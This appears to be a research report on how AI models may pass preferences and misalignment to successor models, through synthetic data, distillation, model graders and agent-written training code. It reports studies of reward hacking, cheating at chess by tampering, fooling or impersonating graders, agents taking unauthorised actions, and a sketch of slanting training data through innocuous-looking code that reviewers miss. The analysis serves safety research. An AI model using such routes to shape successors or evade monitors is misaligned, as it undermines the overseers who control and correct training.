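These results also make it harder to choose models for an experiment. Some checkpoints transmitted preferences well but acquired them poorly, and others did the reverse. Weak transmission between two copies of a model therefore doesn't show that the model would be harmless as a predecessor, since a different successor might acquire its preferences more readily.

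### Preferences in ordinary text

Companies rarely need thousands of random numbers, so it matters whether the effect also occurs with normal prose. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) instructed GPT-4.1 nano to love a particular animal and had it write paraphrases of 1,000 sentences unrelated to animals. A second model scored how faithful each paraphrase was, and the researchers kept only those that scored above 0.95 out of 1. They then trained another copy of GPT-4.1 nano on 10,000 of these.

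Training on paraphrases from a dolphin-loving teacher raised the student's preference for dolphins by 19.1 percentage points relative to training on a neutral teacher's paraphrases. The gain was 11.1 points for eagles, 2.6 for elephants and 2.1 for wolves, while the 3.6-point gain for owls was not statistically significant. The student's preference for dolphins still rose by 18.1 points when the dolphin-loving teacher paraphrased sentences that insulted dolphins. A person checking whether each paraphrase kept the original sentence's meaning would have had no reason to reject this data. Gisler and colleagues suggest recording which model wrote each piece of data and testing that model directly for unwanted traits.

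They used the same model as teacher and student throughout. Draganov, Bhongade and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning Across Models*, found that positive feelings about a person, place or religion could also pass between model families. They had a teacher model, Google's Gemma 3 12B, write short answers to everyday requests, filtered out references to the target, and trained models from the Qwen, OLMo and Gemma families on the answers. All of the trained models came to favour targets such as New York City, the United Kingdom or Ronald Reagan, and the students from other families were about as susceptible as Gemma 3 12B. Tang and colleagues cite a later paper by the same group, *Phantom Transfer* (2026), for this result.

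Draganov and colleagues acknowledge that this isn't strictly subliminal, because the answers keep faint associations with the target. In the pro-New York data, for example, answers repeatedly recommended public transport as a solution to climate change. A commenter on their post preferred the term "subtle generalization" and argued that such data should be easier to monitor than numbers whose effect depends on one model's parameters. The choice of name matters little, however, to whether a predecessor can influence a successor from a different family.

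Some students learned a neighbouring preference instead. Models trained on pro-Stalin data often came to admire Lenin, and further filtering of the pro-Catholic data led students to prefer Eastern Orthodoxy. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, Zhao and Zhong (2026) found more systematically that students sometimes develop preferences similar but not identical to the teacher's. If researchers tested only for admiration of Stalin, they would record the Lenin cases as failures to transmit. The railway chatbot's successor might likewise show no special liking for trains but recommend trams and buses more often.

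### Influence without writing the data

A predecessor can also shape a successor without writing any of the text it learns from. In distillation, a student can learn from the probabilities that a teacher assigns to each possible next token, which contain more information than the chosen token alone. In on-policy distillation, the student writes its own text and the teacher only supplies probabilities for that text. Askin and colleagues note that the later stages of model training increasingly combine on-policy distillation with ordinary fine-tuning.

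Askin and colleagues compared three forms of training, using teachers they had fine-tuned to give harmful responses on one narrow kind of task. Each student started from the same well-behaved model as its teacher and trained on harmless prompts. The original Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, gave harmful but coherent answers 6.7% of the time, and the teachers fine-tuned from it did so 83.3% of the time. The table gives the students' rates after training, with approximate transmission rates in brackets that treat the original model as the control successor.

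| What the student learns from | Harmless prompts on many subjects | Maths problems |
|---|---|---|
| The teacher's text | 57.6% (0.66) | 25.6% (0.25) |
| The student's own text, with the teacher's probabilities for the tokens it chose | 67.2% (0.79) | 24.5% (0.23) |
| The teacher's text, with the teacher's probabilities for every possible token | 71.5% (0.85) | 31.8% (0.33) |

Transfer was far weaker through maths, even though the maths dataset was more than six times as large. This is encouraging for companies whose synthetic data is mostly worked maths solutions, but a quarter of the gap is still substantial.

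When Askin and colleagues had one model write the responses and another supply the probabilities, using Qwen3-14B, the student's misalignment depended more on the model that supplied the probabilities. With a teacher trained to give bad medical tutoring, the student's average rate of harmful answers was 52.8% on the teacher's own text and 51.7% on text from a model trained to give bad summaries about sport. The rate fell to 12.8% when the sport model supplied the probabilities for the medical model's text. Some misalignment also passed through the maths dataset's reference solutions, which neither model wrote, with Llama students of harmful teachers reaching an average of 21.8%.

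In another test, Askin and colleagues removed harmful responses from the student's own text before each update. This discarded 15% to 20% of the samples, but the student became just as misaligned as it did without filtering. A company that records only who wrote its training text could therefore miss the model that most influenced the result.

A shared starting model also appears to matter less in on-policy distillation. Tang and colleagues found that a preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of the 30 pairs they tested, including larger Pythia models and pairs from the Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 families. The student's text didn't mention bears, but the teacher's probabilities could still favour the word. When they excluded animal names from the training signal in a related set-up, transfer fell sharply, though some remained when teacher and student were the same model.

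Most of these studies involve simple tastes or a general tendency towards harm. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) tested whether more complicated traits could pass between copies of the same model. In one experiment, they induced a teacher to cheat at a chess game that a player could win only by tampering with it, for instance by overwriting the board position. They then trained students to match the teacher's probabilities while it wrote number sequences. The students tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model and at most 7.3% for control students.

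In another, they taught a teacher to count letters with 95.2% accuracy. A student trained only on the teacher's answers to unrelated questions improved from 27.3% to 59.8%. A conditional habit transferred less well. The teacher answered in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. Its student did so for 23.5% of those prompts, and never when the prompt contained a man's name or no name. The amount of transfer depended heavily on the training method. When Dubiński and colleagues tried to pass on a complicated numerical function, the student learned part of it when trained on the teacher's probabilities, but only the format of the answers when trained on the teacher's text. These results show that complex traits can transfer, but not how often they would in a company's own training process.

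### Do successful reasoning traces carry dispositions forward?

Forethought argues that reusing reasoning traces could pass behaviour from one generation of models to the next without anyone deciding that it should. It cites experiments like those above, and also argues that training a model to respond in a certain way may teach it to be the sort of speaker who would respond that way. A person who read everything an author had written would get a good idea of what the author was like, and a model may learn from far more of its predecessor's text than anyone could read.

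One objection is that companies keep these traces because they contain working solutions, whatever attitudes they express. The traces that people choose for the values expressed in them are probably a small, well-tracked part of the data and easy to replace. On this view, reusing successful solutions should mainly pass on skill.

However, filtering for success makes a trait less common in the data only if the trait makes success less likely. Suppose a predecessor model writes 1,000 traces, 300 of which show some trait, and traces with and without the trait each succeed half the time. The company keeps the 500 successful traces, and 150 of them show the trait, so the proportion is still 30%.

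If the trait cuts the chance of success from 50% to 25%, the company keeps 75 traces with the trait and 350 without it. The share falls to 75 out of 425, or about 18%. If the trait raises the chance of success to 75%, the share rises to 225 out of 575, or about 39%. In general, if a fraction p of traces show the trait, and traces with and without it succeed at rates a and b, the share among the kept traces is

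p × a / (p × a + (1 − p) × b).

Suppose also that each successor shows the trait exactly as often as its training data does, and writes the traces for the next one. After three rounds of selection, the trait that halves success would fall from 30% to about 5%, while the helpful trait would rise to about 59%. A neutral trait would stay at 30% indefinitely. Real successors may copy a trait more or less strongly, but whether it becomes more or less common depends on how it affects success, and therefore on how the company defines success.

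A model's liking for trains would not affect which of its maths solutions are selected for training, but a tendency to exploit faulty tests could get more of its programs selected, since a program that tricks the test counts as a success unless somebody notices. Developers call exploiting tests in this way reward hacking. Better checking would remove the hacks, but it might leave the habits of thought that lead to them. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (2025), Azarbal and colleagues removed every solution that hacked its tests and paired the rest with a different prompt from the one that had produced them. A model trained on this data still became more inclined to hack.

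Training on the retained solutions probably increased hacking because many of their reasoning traces showed a preoccupation with tests, even though the outcomes were clean. Half of the traces mentioned a test case, 32% stated an intention to pass the tests, and 20% identified a test as incorrect. Subliminal learning can't be the whole explanation, because the same data also increased hacking in other base models.

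Forethought expects developers to be able to overcome narrow, easily noticed habits by writing data that teaches the opposite. It is more concerned about broad attitudes and goals, which may be difficult to change quickly from one generation to the next. This distinction seems reasonable, though none of the experiments above followed a broad goal through several generations of models.

### Does an instilled value survive later training?

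Brazilek and Tidmarsh trained one version of Llama 3.1 8B on about 3,000 documents that presented concern for animals as part of good decision-making. They trained another version on question-and-answer pairs with compassionate replies. Both then received ordinary fine-tuning on material unrelated to animals. Their scores on the test of compassionate reasoning changed as follows:

| Stage | Documents | Question-and-answer pairs | Difference |
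|---|---|---|---|
| Before the unrelated fine-tuning | 76.8% | 40.4% | 36.4 points |
| After 2,500 samples | 47.9% | 41.7% | 6.2 points |
| After 5,000 samples | 52.2% | 51.7% | 0.5 points |

Researchers who stopped at the first row would conclude that documents instil a value far better than question-and-answer pairs, but by the last row that advantage is gone. The initial comparison was also unequal, because the model trained on documents learned from 5.12 million tokens about compassion and the model trained on question-and-answer pairs learned from 0.19 million.

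But the last row doesn't prove that the value disappeared. The document-trained model lost almost 25 points overall, but the gap closed between 2,500 and 5,000 samples because the other model improved by 10 points. That model had also learned from pro-animal data, so it can't be a control successor. A model given only the unrelated fine-tuning might have scored much lower than either.

In a separate experiment, Brazilek and Tidmarsh used a more suitable control, comparing a model trained on animal-welfare documents with one trained on documents about urban density. The animal-welfare model showed more compassion towards humans, and this difference remained statistically significant after later fine-tuning. So whether this kind of data seems to have a lasting effect can depend on the comparison and the trait.

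The type and order of later training also matter. In another experiment by Brazilek and Tidmarsh, ordinary fine-tuning greatly reduced the compassion scores, while reinforcement learning with feedback from an AI model did not. *Alignment Pretraining*, the study that asked models to design a successor's training, found that values learned from documents persisted through post-training. Brazilek and Tidmarsh suggest that the order may explain the difference, since they added documents to a model that had already learned to follow instructions, while the earlier study started with a model that hadn't.

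Askin and colleagues provide further evidence that later training can undo an unwanted trait. They took models that narrow fine-tuning had made harmful and trained them on harmless responses. Harmful answers fell to nearly zero in most cases, even when the new data covered a different task. The models had received extensive safety training before the narrow fine-tuning, so restoring their original behaviour may have been easier than erasing a new value would be.

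An experimenter who wants to find out how much of a predecessor's influence remains in the finished model therefore has to put the successor and its control through the same later stages and measure both after each one. The amount of data matters as well as the order of the stages. Companies use far more documents and far more later fine-tuning than Brazilek and Tidmarsh did, and nobody can infer from 5,000 samples how the effects of the two would compare at that scale.

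## Who grades the next model's outputs?

A company can split the work of grading a successor model between people and models. In reinforcement learning, the successor learns from scores, and producing them involves writing a rubric and applying it to particular answers. Many developers also train a reward model, a network that learns from past judgements to predict how a grader would score a new answer. After training, a person or model scores the final evaluations that help people decide whether to release the successor.

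The railway chatbot could favour trains in any of these jobs, but some would leave clearer evidence than others. If it wrote the rubric, it might award extra marks for low-carbon travel, and a reviewer could read that line and delete it. If it applied a rubric written by a person, it might score train itineraries slightly higher, and the only evidence would be a long list of plausible scores. If developers trained a reward model on those scores, the reward model could keep giving train itineraries higher scores long after they had retired the chatbot.

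Models have done some of this grading for years. Early chatbot developers paid people to compare pairs of answers and trained a reward model on the comparisons. Anthropic's Constitutional AI replaced many of these human judgements with judgements from a model that followed a list of written principles. The model also uses the principles to critique and revise its own responses during training (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic has trained Claude with versions of this method since 2023.

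### Rubrics

People have the main say over Anthropic's criteria. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, January 2026) describes the values and behaviour Anthropic wants from Claude, and the company treats it as the final authority over all other training. Its two lead authors are people, but it also credits "several Claude models" as authors. Earlier versions of Claude therefore had some influence on the text, though anyone can read the result.

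The constitution is too general to serve as a marking scheme by itself. Under it, Claude should balance honesty with compassion, for example, but a grader still has to decide what that means for a reply to somebody with a hopeless business plan. Narrower rubrics can settle such cases, but a company may need a great many of them. DeepSeek's technical report on its V3.2 model (2025) describes a grader that uses a separate rubric for each prompt in general tasks. Writing rubrics by hand for a large set of prompts would take people a long time, so a company might well give this work to a model.

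The Chinese developer Moonshot AI combined several kinds of rubric for its open model Kimi K2, according to the model's 2025 technical report. Some set out core values for the model, others aimed to prevent reward hacking, and Moonshot's data team wrote more for particular kinds of instruction. In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude agents a research project on how a weak model could supervise a stronger one. The agents designed every experiment, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric.

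### Applying the rubric

Models do much more of the grading itself. Claude uses the constitution to rank possible responses, and Anthropic says it can train future versions of Claude on these rankings. This is a clear case of a model grading for its successor. But Anthropic doesn't say what share of the rankings comes from Claude or how often a person checks them.

OpenAI set out its position in guidelines published on 28 September 2026. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways*, the guidelines recommend hiding a model's step-by-step reasoning from automated graders and tuning the graders to penalise attempts to exploit the test environment.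 OpenAI calls these guidelines initial and expects them to change, so they are better evidence of what it thinks developers should do than of how its graders worked in any particular run.

The rule hides the reasoning because a model might otherwise learn to make it look good to the grader, which would make it less useful to people who monitor it for signs of misbehaviour. The rule also limits what a biased grader can reward directly. If the railway chatbot saw only final itineraries, it couldn't give extra marks for enthusiastic thoughts about trains. But it could still favour the itineraries those thoughts tended to produce, and training would then reinforce the thoughts along with the answers.

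Open-weight developers, who release their models' parameters, often describe their graders in more detail. Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) lists three sources of reward for general tasks. Programs check some answers against fixed rules. A predecessor model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, scores others by comparing them with a reference answer, which leaves less room for its own biases to affect the score. For questions without a reference answer, Alibaba trained a reward model on human preferences.

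Moonshot went further by having Kimi K2 use the rubrics to rank its own answers in pairs. Because the grader and the successor were versions of the same model, this set-up is a natural one for experimenters to copy.

### Reward models and final evaluations

A company can say it uses a reward model without saying who made the judgements it was trained on. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that OpenAI is improving its reward models so that they detect and discourage unsafe behaviour across more tasks. OpenAI's staff could do this by collecting human judgements, having a model label examples, or both. If a model supplied 45,000 of 50,000 comparisons, the reward model would mostly learn to reproduce that model's judgement, even though people had designed and approved the training.

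Throughout training, Moonshot updated Kimi K2's ability to grade by using tasks whose answers a program could check. This should make the grader better at recognising correct work. It offers less protection against a preference for trains, because no program can check whether a family should take the train or fly to Lyon.

People usually make the final decisions about a model, but they may rely on scores from other models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and again before it reaches outside customers. A lenient grader could influence such a review if the reviewers rely on its scores. Anthropic uses a Claude model to judge whether coding sessions with Claude succeeded. By that measure, Claude's success rate on the most open-ended tasks reached 76% in May 2026. Those scores don't directly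 train Claude's successor, but they could affect which work Anthropic gives to agents next.

### How a biased grader changes the successor

Suppose a grader gives slightly higher scores to answers with some trait. A standard result shows how much more common the trait would become if training worked perfectly.

Let x be a prompt and y a possible answer. The starting model gives answer y with probability π₀(y|x), and the model in training gives it with probability π(y|x). The grader's score is r(x, y). Developers often subtract a penalty for drifting from the starting model, partly to stop the successor from collapsing into a few high-scoring phrases. The positive number β sets the strength of that penalty. For each prompt, training then tries to maximise

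E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π₀).

Here E is the average over the answers that the model in training would give, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far two probability distributions differ:

KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(y|x) log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)],

where Σ adds up the terms for all possible answers y. The divergence is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. The best possible policy, meaning the best rule for assigning probabilities to answers, is

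π\*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

Each answer's new probability is its old probability multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its score, then divided by Z(x). Z(x) is the sum of π₀(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) over all answers y, so the new probabilities add up to 1.

To see why this policy is the best, substitute π\* into the quantity that training maximises. That quantity becomes

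β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π\*).

The first term doesn't depend on π, and the second is never positive. The total is therefore highest when the second term is zero, which happens only when π equals π\*.

Now suppose the railway chatbot is the grader. It scores all answers to a travel question equally, except that it adds a bonus of 2β to answers that recommend a train. The formula multiplies the probability of each train answer by exp(2), or about 7.4, before dividing by Z(x). If a share p of the starting model's answers recommend trains, the new share is

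7.4p / (7.4p + 1 − p).

| Share of train answers before training | Share after training |
|---|---|
| 50% | 88% |
| 20% | 65% |
| 1% | 7% |
| 0.1% | 0.7% |
| 0% | 0% |

This has the same form as the earlier formula for filtering reasoning traces by success. A bonus of 2β changes the proportions in the same way as a filter that keeps train answers 7.4 times as often as other answers.

The same bias can therefore produce very different transmission rates. Suppose the chatbot recommends trains 80% of the time, and a control grader with no preference leaves the successor's starting share unchanged. If that share is 20%, the transmission rate is (65 − 20) / (80 − 20), or 0.75. If it is 0.1%, the rate is below 0.01. A successor that starts at 50% ends up recommending trains more often than the chatbot does, with a rate of about 1.27, because the grader rewards the trait without trying to match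 its own frequency.

A grader can reinforce a behaviour only after the successor produces it, while writing the training data can introduce a behaviour the successor has never shown. An experimenter who reports that a grader did not transmit a trait should therefore also report how often the successor showed that trait before training.

A rare trait can still become common. If the company used each successor as the starting model for the next round and kept the same biased grader, the share would rise from 0.1% to 0.7%, 5%, 29% and then 75% over four rounds. If it returned to the original starting model each time, the share would be 0.7% after every round.

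### Limits of the formula

Real training rarely reaches the ideal policy, because developers stop after a limited number of steps and the successor learns only from the answers it produces. If one answer in a million had the trait and training sampled 100,000 answers, the trait would have only about a 10% chance of appearing at all. The grader would usually have no answers with the trait to reward, although the formula predicts a small increase in the trait.

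The strength of the penalty matters too. If developers halved β and the grader's bonus stayed the same size, the bonus would be worth four times the new β, and a trait that began at 20% would rise to about 93%. Some developers drop the penalty altogether, in which case the formula no longer applies and nothing in the training objective keeps the successor close to its starting point. But the rest of the rubric may work against the trait. If an answer that recommended a train also lost marks worth 2β for poor advice, the bonus and the loss would cancel and the share would stay at 20%.

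The formula also treats each answer as separate, but a neural network uses the same parameters for all of them. Rewarding train itineraries might make the successor praise railways in history essays, even though the grader never scored any history essays. So a trait that never appeared in training can emerge as a side effect of rewarding something else.

A successor's beliefs about its grader could have a similar effect. OpenAI designed an experiment to test this using two ways of writing a loop in a computer program. It trained a model on invented documents in which graders reward list comprehensions, while the user, OpenAI's leadership or, as a control, a fictional European regulation favors ordinary for-loops. The same loop can't be written both ways, so the model's code would show which preference it followed. If models follow what they have read about graders, a trait could spread before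 any grader had rewarded it. A predecessor that wrote documents about grading could then influence the successor even if it never graded an answer.

Finally, a successor can learn to fool the grader instead of acquiring the trait the grader favours. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) note in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* that models trained against a model grader may learn to cheat too subtly for it to notice, or to impersonate the grader. Penalising detected cheating can therefore leave the successor with cheating that the monitor misses. Hu and colleagues instead direct what the model learns from detected cheating into a separate set of parameters, which they remove after training. In small models with simple monitors, this could prevent even cheating that the monitors couldn't detect.

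### Do models favour answers like their own?

A model grader that generally gives higher scores to answers resembling its own could pass on its habits even without a specific preference for trains. Researchers call this self-preference. It is hard to measure because a strong model's own answers may deserve higher scores.

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, addressed this problem with questions in mathematics, factual knowledge and programming, where they could check the answers. They had models from seven families compare their own answers with those of other models. Stronger models preferred their own answers more often, but much of this preference was justified because those answers were better. But when their own answers were wrong, stronger models were more likely than weaker ones to prefer them anyway. Having the grader write a long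 chain of reasoning before its verdict reduced this error.

These results are reassuring about a strong grader's average accuracy, but less so about the mistakes it passes on. A predecessor that holds a false belief may reward its successor for sharing it, and the predecessor's own judgement is least useful for catching that kind of mistake.

Many dispositions can't be graded against a right answer. For open-ended text, *Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou et al., 2025) used human experts' ratings to account for differences in quality. The data covered more than 5,000 pairs of prompts and answers, with scores from nine model graders. Some graders, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, gave their own answers systematically higher scores than the human ratings could explain. They also favoured answers from other models in the same family. This family bias matters for goal transmission because when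 a company grades with its own models, the grader and the successor will usually be from the same family.

Neither study used the biased scores to train a successor. Self-preference might affect that training less than one would expect, because if the grader added the same bonus to every answer the successor gave, the bonus would also increase Z(x) in the formula by the same factor and cancel out. Self-preference can change the successor's behaviour only if the bonus differs between answers. It would thus have most effect on a successor when only some of its answers resemble the grader's, and it would favour those answers.

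The effect may be larger when one model both writes the training data and grades the result. In *Preference Leakage* (2025), Li and colleagues trained student models on text from one model, then had that model or a related one judge them. The judges favoured the students they were related to. Brazilek and Tidmarsh's comparison of three writers carries this risk, since Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite graded a successor trained on documents it had written.

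The same concern applies to one of Anthropic's measures of research judgement. Anthropic selected 129 moments at which a researcher had taken an unhelpful detour, and asked Claude models what they would have done next. Another Claude model, which could see how the session ended, chose between the model's suggestion and the researcher's actual choice. It preferred the suggestion from Anthropic's best model 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. A constant bias towards Claude would raise both figures without explaining the increase, but a bias towards newer Claude models could explain part of it. Researchers could test for either bias by judging a sample of the pairs themselves, without knowing which option came from a model.

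## Can agents change training code and start training runs?

Agents write most of the new code at some AI companies, and Anthropic has let them work directly on the computing clusters that train its models. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its production codebase (the shared code the company runs), up from low single digits before February 2025. Google has reported 75% for its new code.

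### What the code shares measure

Anthropic's leaders have also estimated 90% or more, but that figure includes scripts and experimental code. The 80% figure includes only lines merged to production. Anthropic considers it conservative because its records miss some of Claude's work and some of the remaining lines came from automatic code generators rather than people.

Code outside production could matter as much for goal transmission as production code. A researcher's script for a single experiment may never enter the production codebase, but it could build a dataset or compare two candidate models.

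We also can't tell from Claude's share of merged lines who wrote the lines that affect a successor. If engineers merge a million lines in a month and 2,000 of those lines load and mix the training data, Claude's share could be above 80% whether people or Claude wrote all 2,000, because they can change the share by at most 0.2 percentage points.

Between April and June 2026, a typical engineer at Anthropic also merged about eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, since it measures quantity rather than quality. But more code still gives reviewers more to read, and human review has become a bottleneck at the company.

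Anthropic therefore has an automated Claude reviewer check every proposed change for bugs, security flaws and other defects before anyone can merge it. In a retrospective test, the company found that this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, its chat website, before they reached production.

That is good evidence that automated review can catch faults that break a product, but much weaker evidence that it can catch a patch that slants the training data, because such a patch needn't crash anything. A Claude reviewer might also overlook a preference it shares with the Claude model that wrote the patch. Anthropic could test this by planting slanted patches in training code and comparing how often reviewers from different model families catch them.

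### The speed-up test

Each time Anthropic releases a Claude model, it gives the model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. Claude rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. The new version must pass the same correctness checks as the old one.

In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the training code about 3 times as fast on average, and in April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. Anthropic estimates that a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make the code 4 times as fast.

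Anthropic warns against treating these numbers as real-world training speed-ups, because they depend heavily on how much the starting code could be improved. Comparing the models is more informative, since they all had the same task.

People set the goal and the correctness checks in advance, so the test shows that Claude is very good at rewriting training code to meet a target someone else chose, but not that it can choose a good target.

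The checks also determine what else a rewrite could change. A strict check could compare the small model's parameters after 100 training steps with those from the original code, and a rewrite that skipped some of the training examples would fail it. A looser check might require only that the finished model predict text about as well as one trained with the original code. A rewrite that skipped the longest 1% of examples could pass that check, and an agent would have an innocent reason to skip them, because training would be faster. If those examples were mostly flight itineraries, the successor would learn from less material about flying. Anthropic doesn't specify in its post which kind of check the test uses.

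### Small experiments

The clearest public case of agents running their own training experiments is the Anthropic project mentioned earlier, in which agents studied how a weak model could supervise a stronger one. Anthropic measured how much of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of this gap in roughly a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of computing. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* adds that nine agents worked in parallel and shared their findings on a common forum.

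The comparison makes the agents look somewhat better than it should, because two people on ordinary hours would have worked only about 80 hours in a week. The method the agents found also didn't transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic releases.

OpenAI has published a broader measure, the number of experiments per active experimenter. In August 2026, it reached its highest level since the company began tracking it in January 2025. The increase coincided with greater use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, but OpenAI notes that its available computing power also grew significantly. Researchers with more computing power would probably have run more experiments even without agents.

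The measure also doesn't show who started each experiment. An agent might have launched it or only written the code for a person to launch. Nor does the measure account for size, so ten short tests on a single chip would count for more than one run across a thousand chips. Because the average covers only active experimenters, it could rise if people who run few experiments stopped running any. A minority of heavy users may also account for much of the record, as they may for the agents' running time.

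### Access to shared infrastructure

An agent on a shared cluster can affect far more than its own experiment. In one of Anthropic's examples, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the cluster and a little text about the incident. Claude worked through the running jobs, testing one environment setting at a time, until it found an obscure debugging flag that triggered the crash. It then reproduced the crash reliably and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, while Anthropic would normally expect it to take two or three days.

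Claude almost certainly had to run a job with the flag switched on to reproduce the crash, so it could evidently start at least small test jobs. Anthropic doesn't say whether Claude or the engineer then applied the fix to the other jobs, so an experimenter copying this setting would have to choose. If Claude only recommended the fix, a person could inspect the single changed flag, but if Claude applied it, it could change settings on tens of thousands of jobs at once.

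According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026), the company would have refused outright in May 2025 to give Claude enough access to take down an internal service. A year later, it described that level of access as routine. An internal service could be anything from a staff dashboard to the program that schedules training jobs, so this doesn't establish how much access Claude has to training.

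The company's risk reports are more specific about training. According to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, staff used Claude Opus 4.6 for research, model training, data generation and security, "both with and without human operators". Anthropic also gave two examples of how a model's use affects the risk of sabotage. If people reviewed and revised all of a rather unreliable model's work, sabotage with serious consequences would be very unlikely. If models routinely carried out major technical work with very little oversight, as senior staff do, such sabotage would be highly plausible, depending on the models' goals and how well people monitored them. Anthropic judged the actual risk in February to be very low but not negligible.

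The August report covers a more capable system that Anthropic calls Model 2. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic uses Model 2 heavily to write software, generate training data and automate engineering tasks. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* notes that the company intends Model 2 only for internal use. Outside experimenters therefore can't test Model 2, which may be doing much of the work on its successors, and have to use a public model instead.

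The permissions a company intends to grant can differ from the access its agents actually have. Mowshowitz's list of problems disclosed in the August report includes a case of unmonitored, unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources. Later that month, Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had extended its monitoring to most other internal uses of its frontier agents and was building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards.

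### The main training run, and who approves it

A successful experiment affects a released model only if somebody uses its result in a core training run. OpenAI describes a process in which researchers design an improvement, write tests for it, build the infrastructure to try it at scale, look for bugs and unsafe behaviour, and finally add the best ideas to a core run. Agents could do much of this technical work without being able to start the core run.

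OpenAI says that people decide whether to scale a system up, but the public accounts contain little about who approves each kind of work:

| | What agents reportedly do | What the companies disclose about approval |
|---|---|---|
| Small experiments | Design and run tests within a problem that people have set | People chose the problem and rubric in Anthropic's project; Anthropic names nobody who approved individual runs |
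| Shared infrastructure | Diagnose failures on a live cluster | Anthropic requires automated review before merging code, but names nobody who approves commands on a live system |
| Main training run | Contribute code; OpenAI's agents also monitor training runs, though it doesn't say which ones | OpenAI says people decide, but names no person or committee |

OpenAI has been clearer about who can stop a run. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a monitoring system that pages the safety, security and research teams when it detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary. If those teams can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This procedure covers security violations, so an agent that shifted a data mixture slightly, using access it was supposed to have, might never set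 off the alarm.

The missing names limit what an experimenter can reproduce. In the small-experiment setting, the experimenter could reasonably let the predecessor start runs within a fixed computing budget. Letting it start the main training run by itself would go beyond anything OpenAI or Anthropic has described.

### OpenAI's restrictions of July and August 2026

A company can also withdraw permissions. OpenAI took several steps to do this, including shutting down its isolated training environments on 20 July and pausing frontier models in its research clusters wherever a run could execute code or use tools with access to the internet.

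OpenAI fairly quickly restored a more limited and secure way to run code. It then reviewed workloads one at a time to decide which could safely resume. The new rules required stronger isolation for programs written by a model and for software that a model's output might compromise. OpenAI also reduced standing privileges, which are permissions an account holds all the time rather than only for a particular task.

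OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) describes this as a pause in some aspects of training. Some work continued under stronger controls, while the largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold after the two weeks ended.

Further restrictions on 7 August confined Astra to higher-security research environments. OpenAI said the measures included isolated testing environments and restricted access to networks and tools. On 18 August, OpenAI had yet to move a significant number of Astra workloads to the new environments and was moving safety and alignment work first.

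OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company restarted the large run on 28 August, once the new requirements were in place, while still holding back some smaller experimental runs. A run's size is therefore a poor guide to how strictly a company controls it. A large run in a secure environment may go ahead while a small one waits for someone to move it there.

The first restrictions sharply reduced the computing power that OpenAI used for reinforcement learning, as teams rebuilt their workflows. Between 20 July and 6 August, most of the computing power still used for Astra-class experiments went to testing the safety and security improvements.

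The second set of restrictions mainly moved computing power between models. The changes given earlier (down 59.2% for Astra-class models and up 17.2% for others, offsetting about 85% of the drop) are enough to work out how large Astra's share was. If A is the earlier allocation to Astra-class models and B the earlier allocation to all others, then

0.172B ≈ 0.85 × 0.592A,

so B ≈ 2.9A. Astra-class models had therefore been using about a quarter of the computing power in the workloads that OpenAI analysed. A week later they were using about a tenth, while the total had fallen by only 2% or so.

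OpenAI interprets this as substitution, and researchers there also reported finding other uses for computing power they could no longer use on Astra. For goal transmission, this means a rule about one model may move the work elsewhere without reducing it. If an agent's edits to shared training code affected all models, a restriction on Astra would leave most of those edits in use.

The restrictions also applied mainly to models that ran code inside the research clusters, including models in training. OpenAI's posts don't describe a similar change in what its researchers' coding agents could edit. An agent allowed to change a data-loading program on 19 July might still have been allowed to change it on 21 July, even if the run that needed the program couldn't start. An experimenter modeling the summer of 2026 should therefore set permission to edit code separately from permission to run it.

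Agents at both companies have taken unauthorised actions, so an agent with technical access to a system might not leave it alone even if instructed to.

### How training code could carry a goal

Code can change what a successor learns without stating a goal, for example by changing the mix of training data. Developers often remove near-duplicate examples because repetition wastes computing power. The railway chatbot might write a program that discards examples that are too similar. Flight itineraries could be especially repetitive, with the same airports, check-in times and baggage rules. If the program removed 150 of 300 flight itineraries but only 10 of 100 train itineraries, the share of trains would rise from 25% to 37.5%. A reviewer would see a sensible program that removes slightly too many examples.

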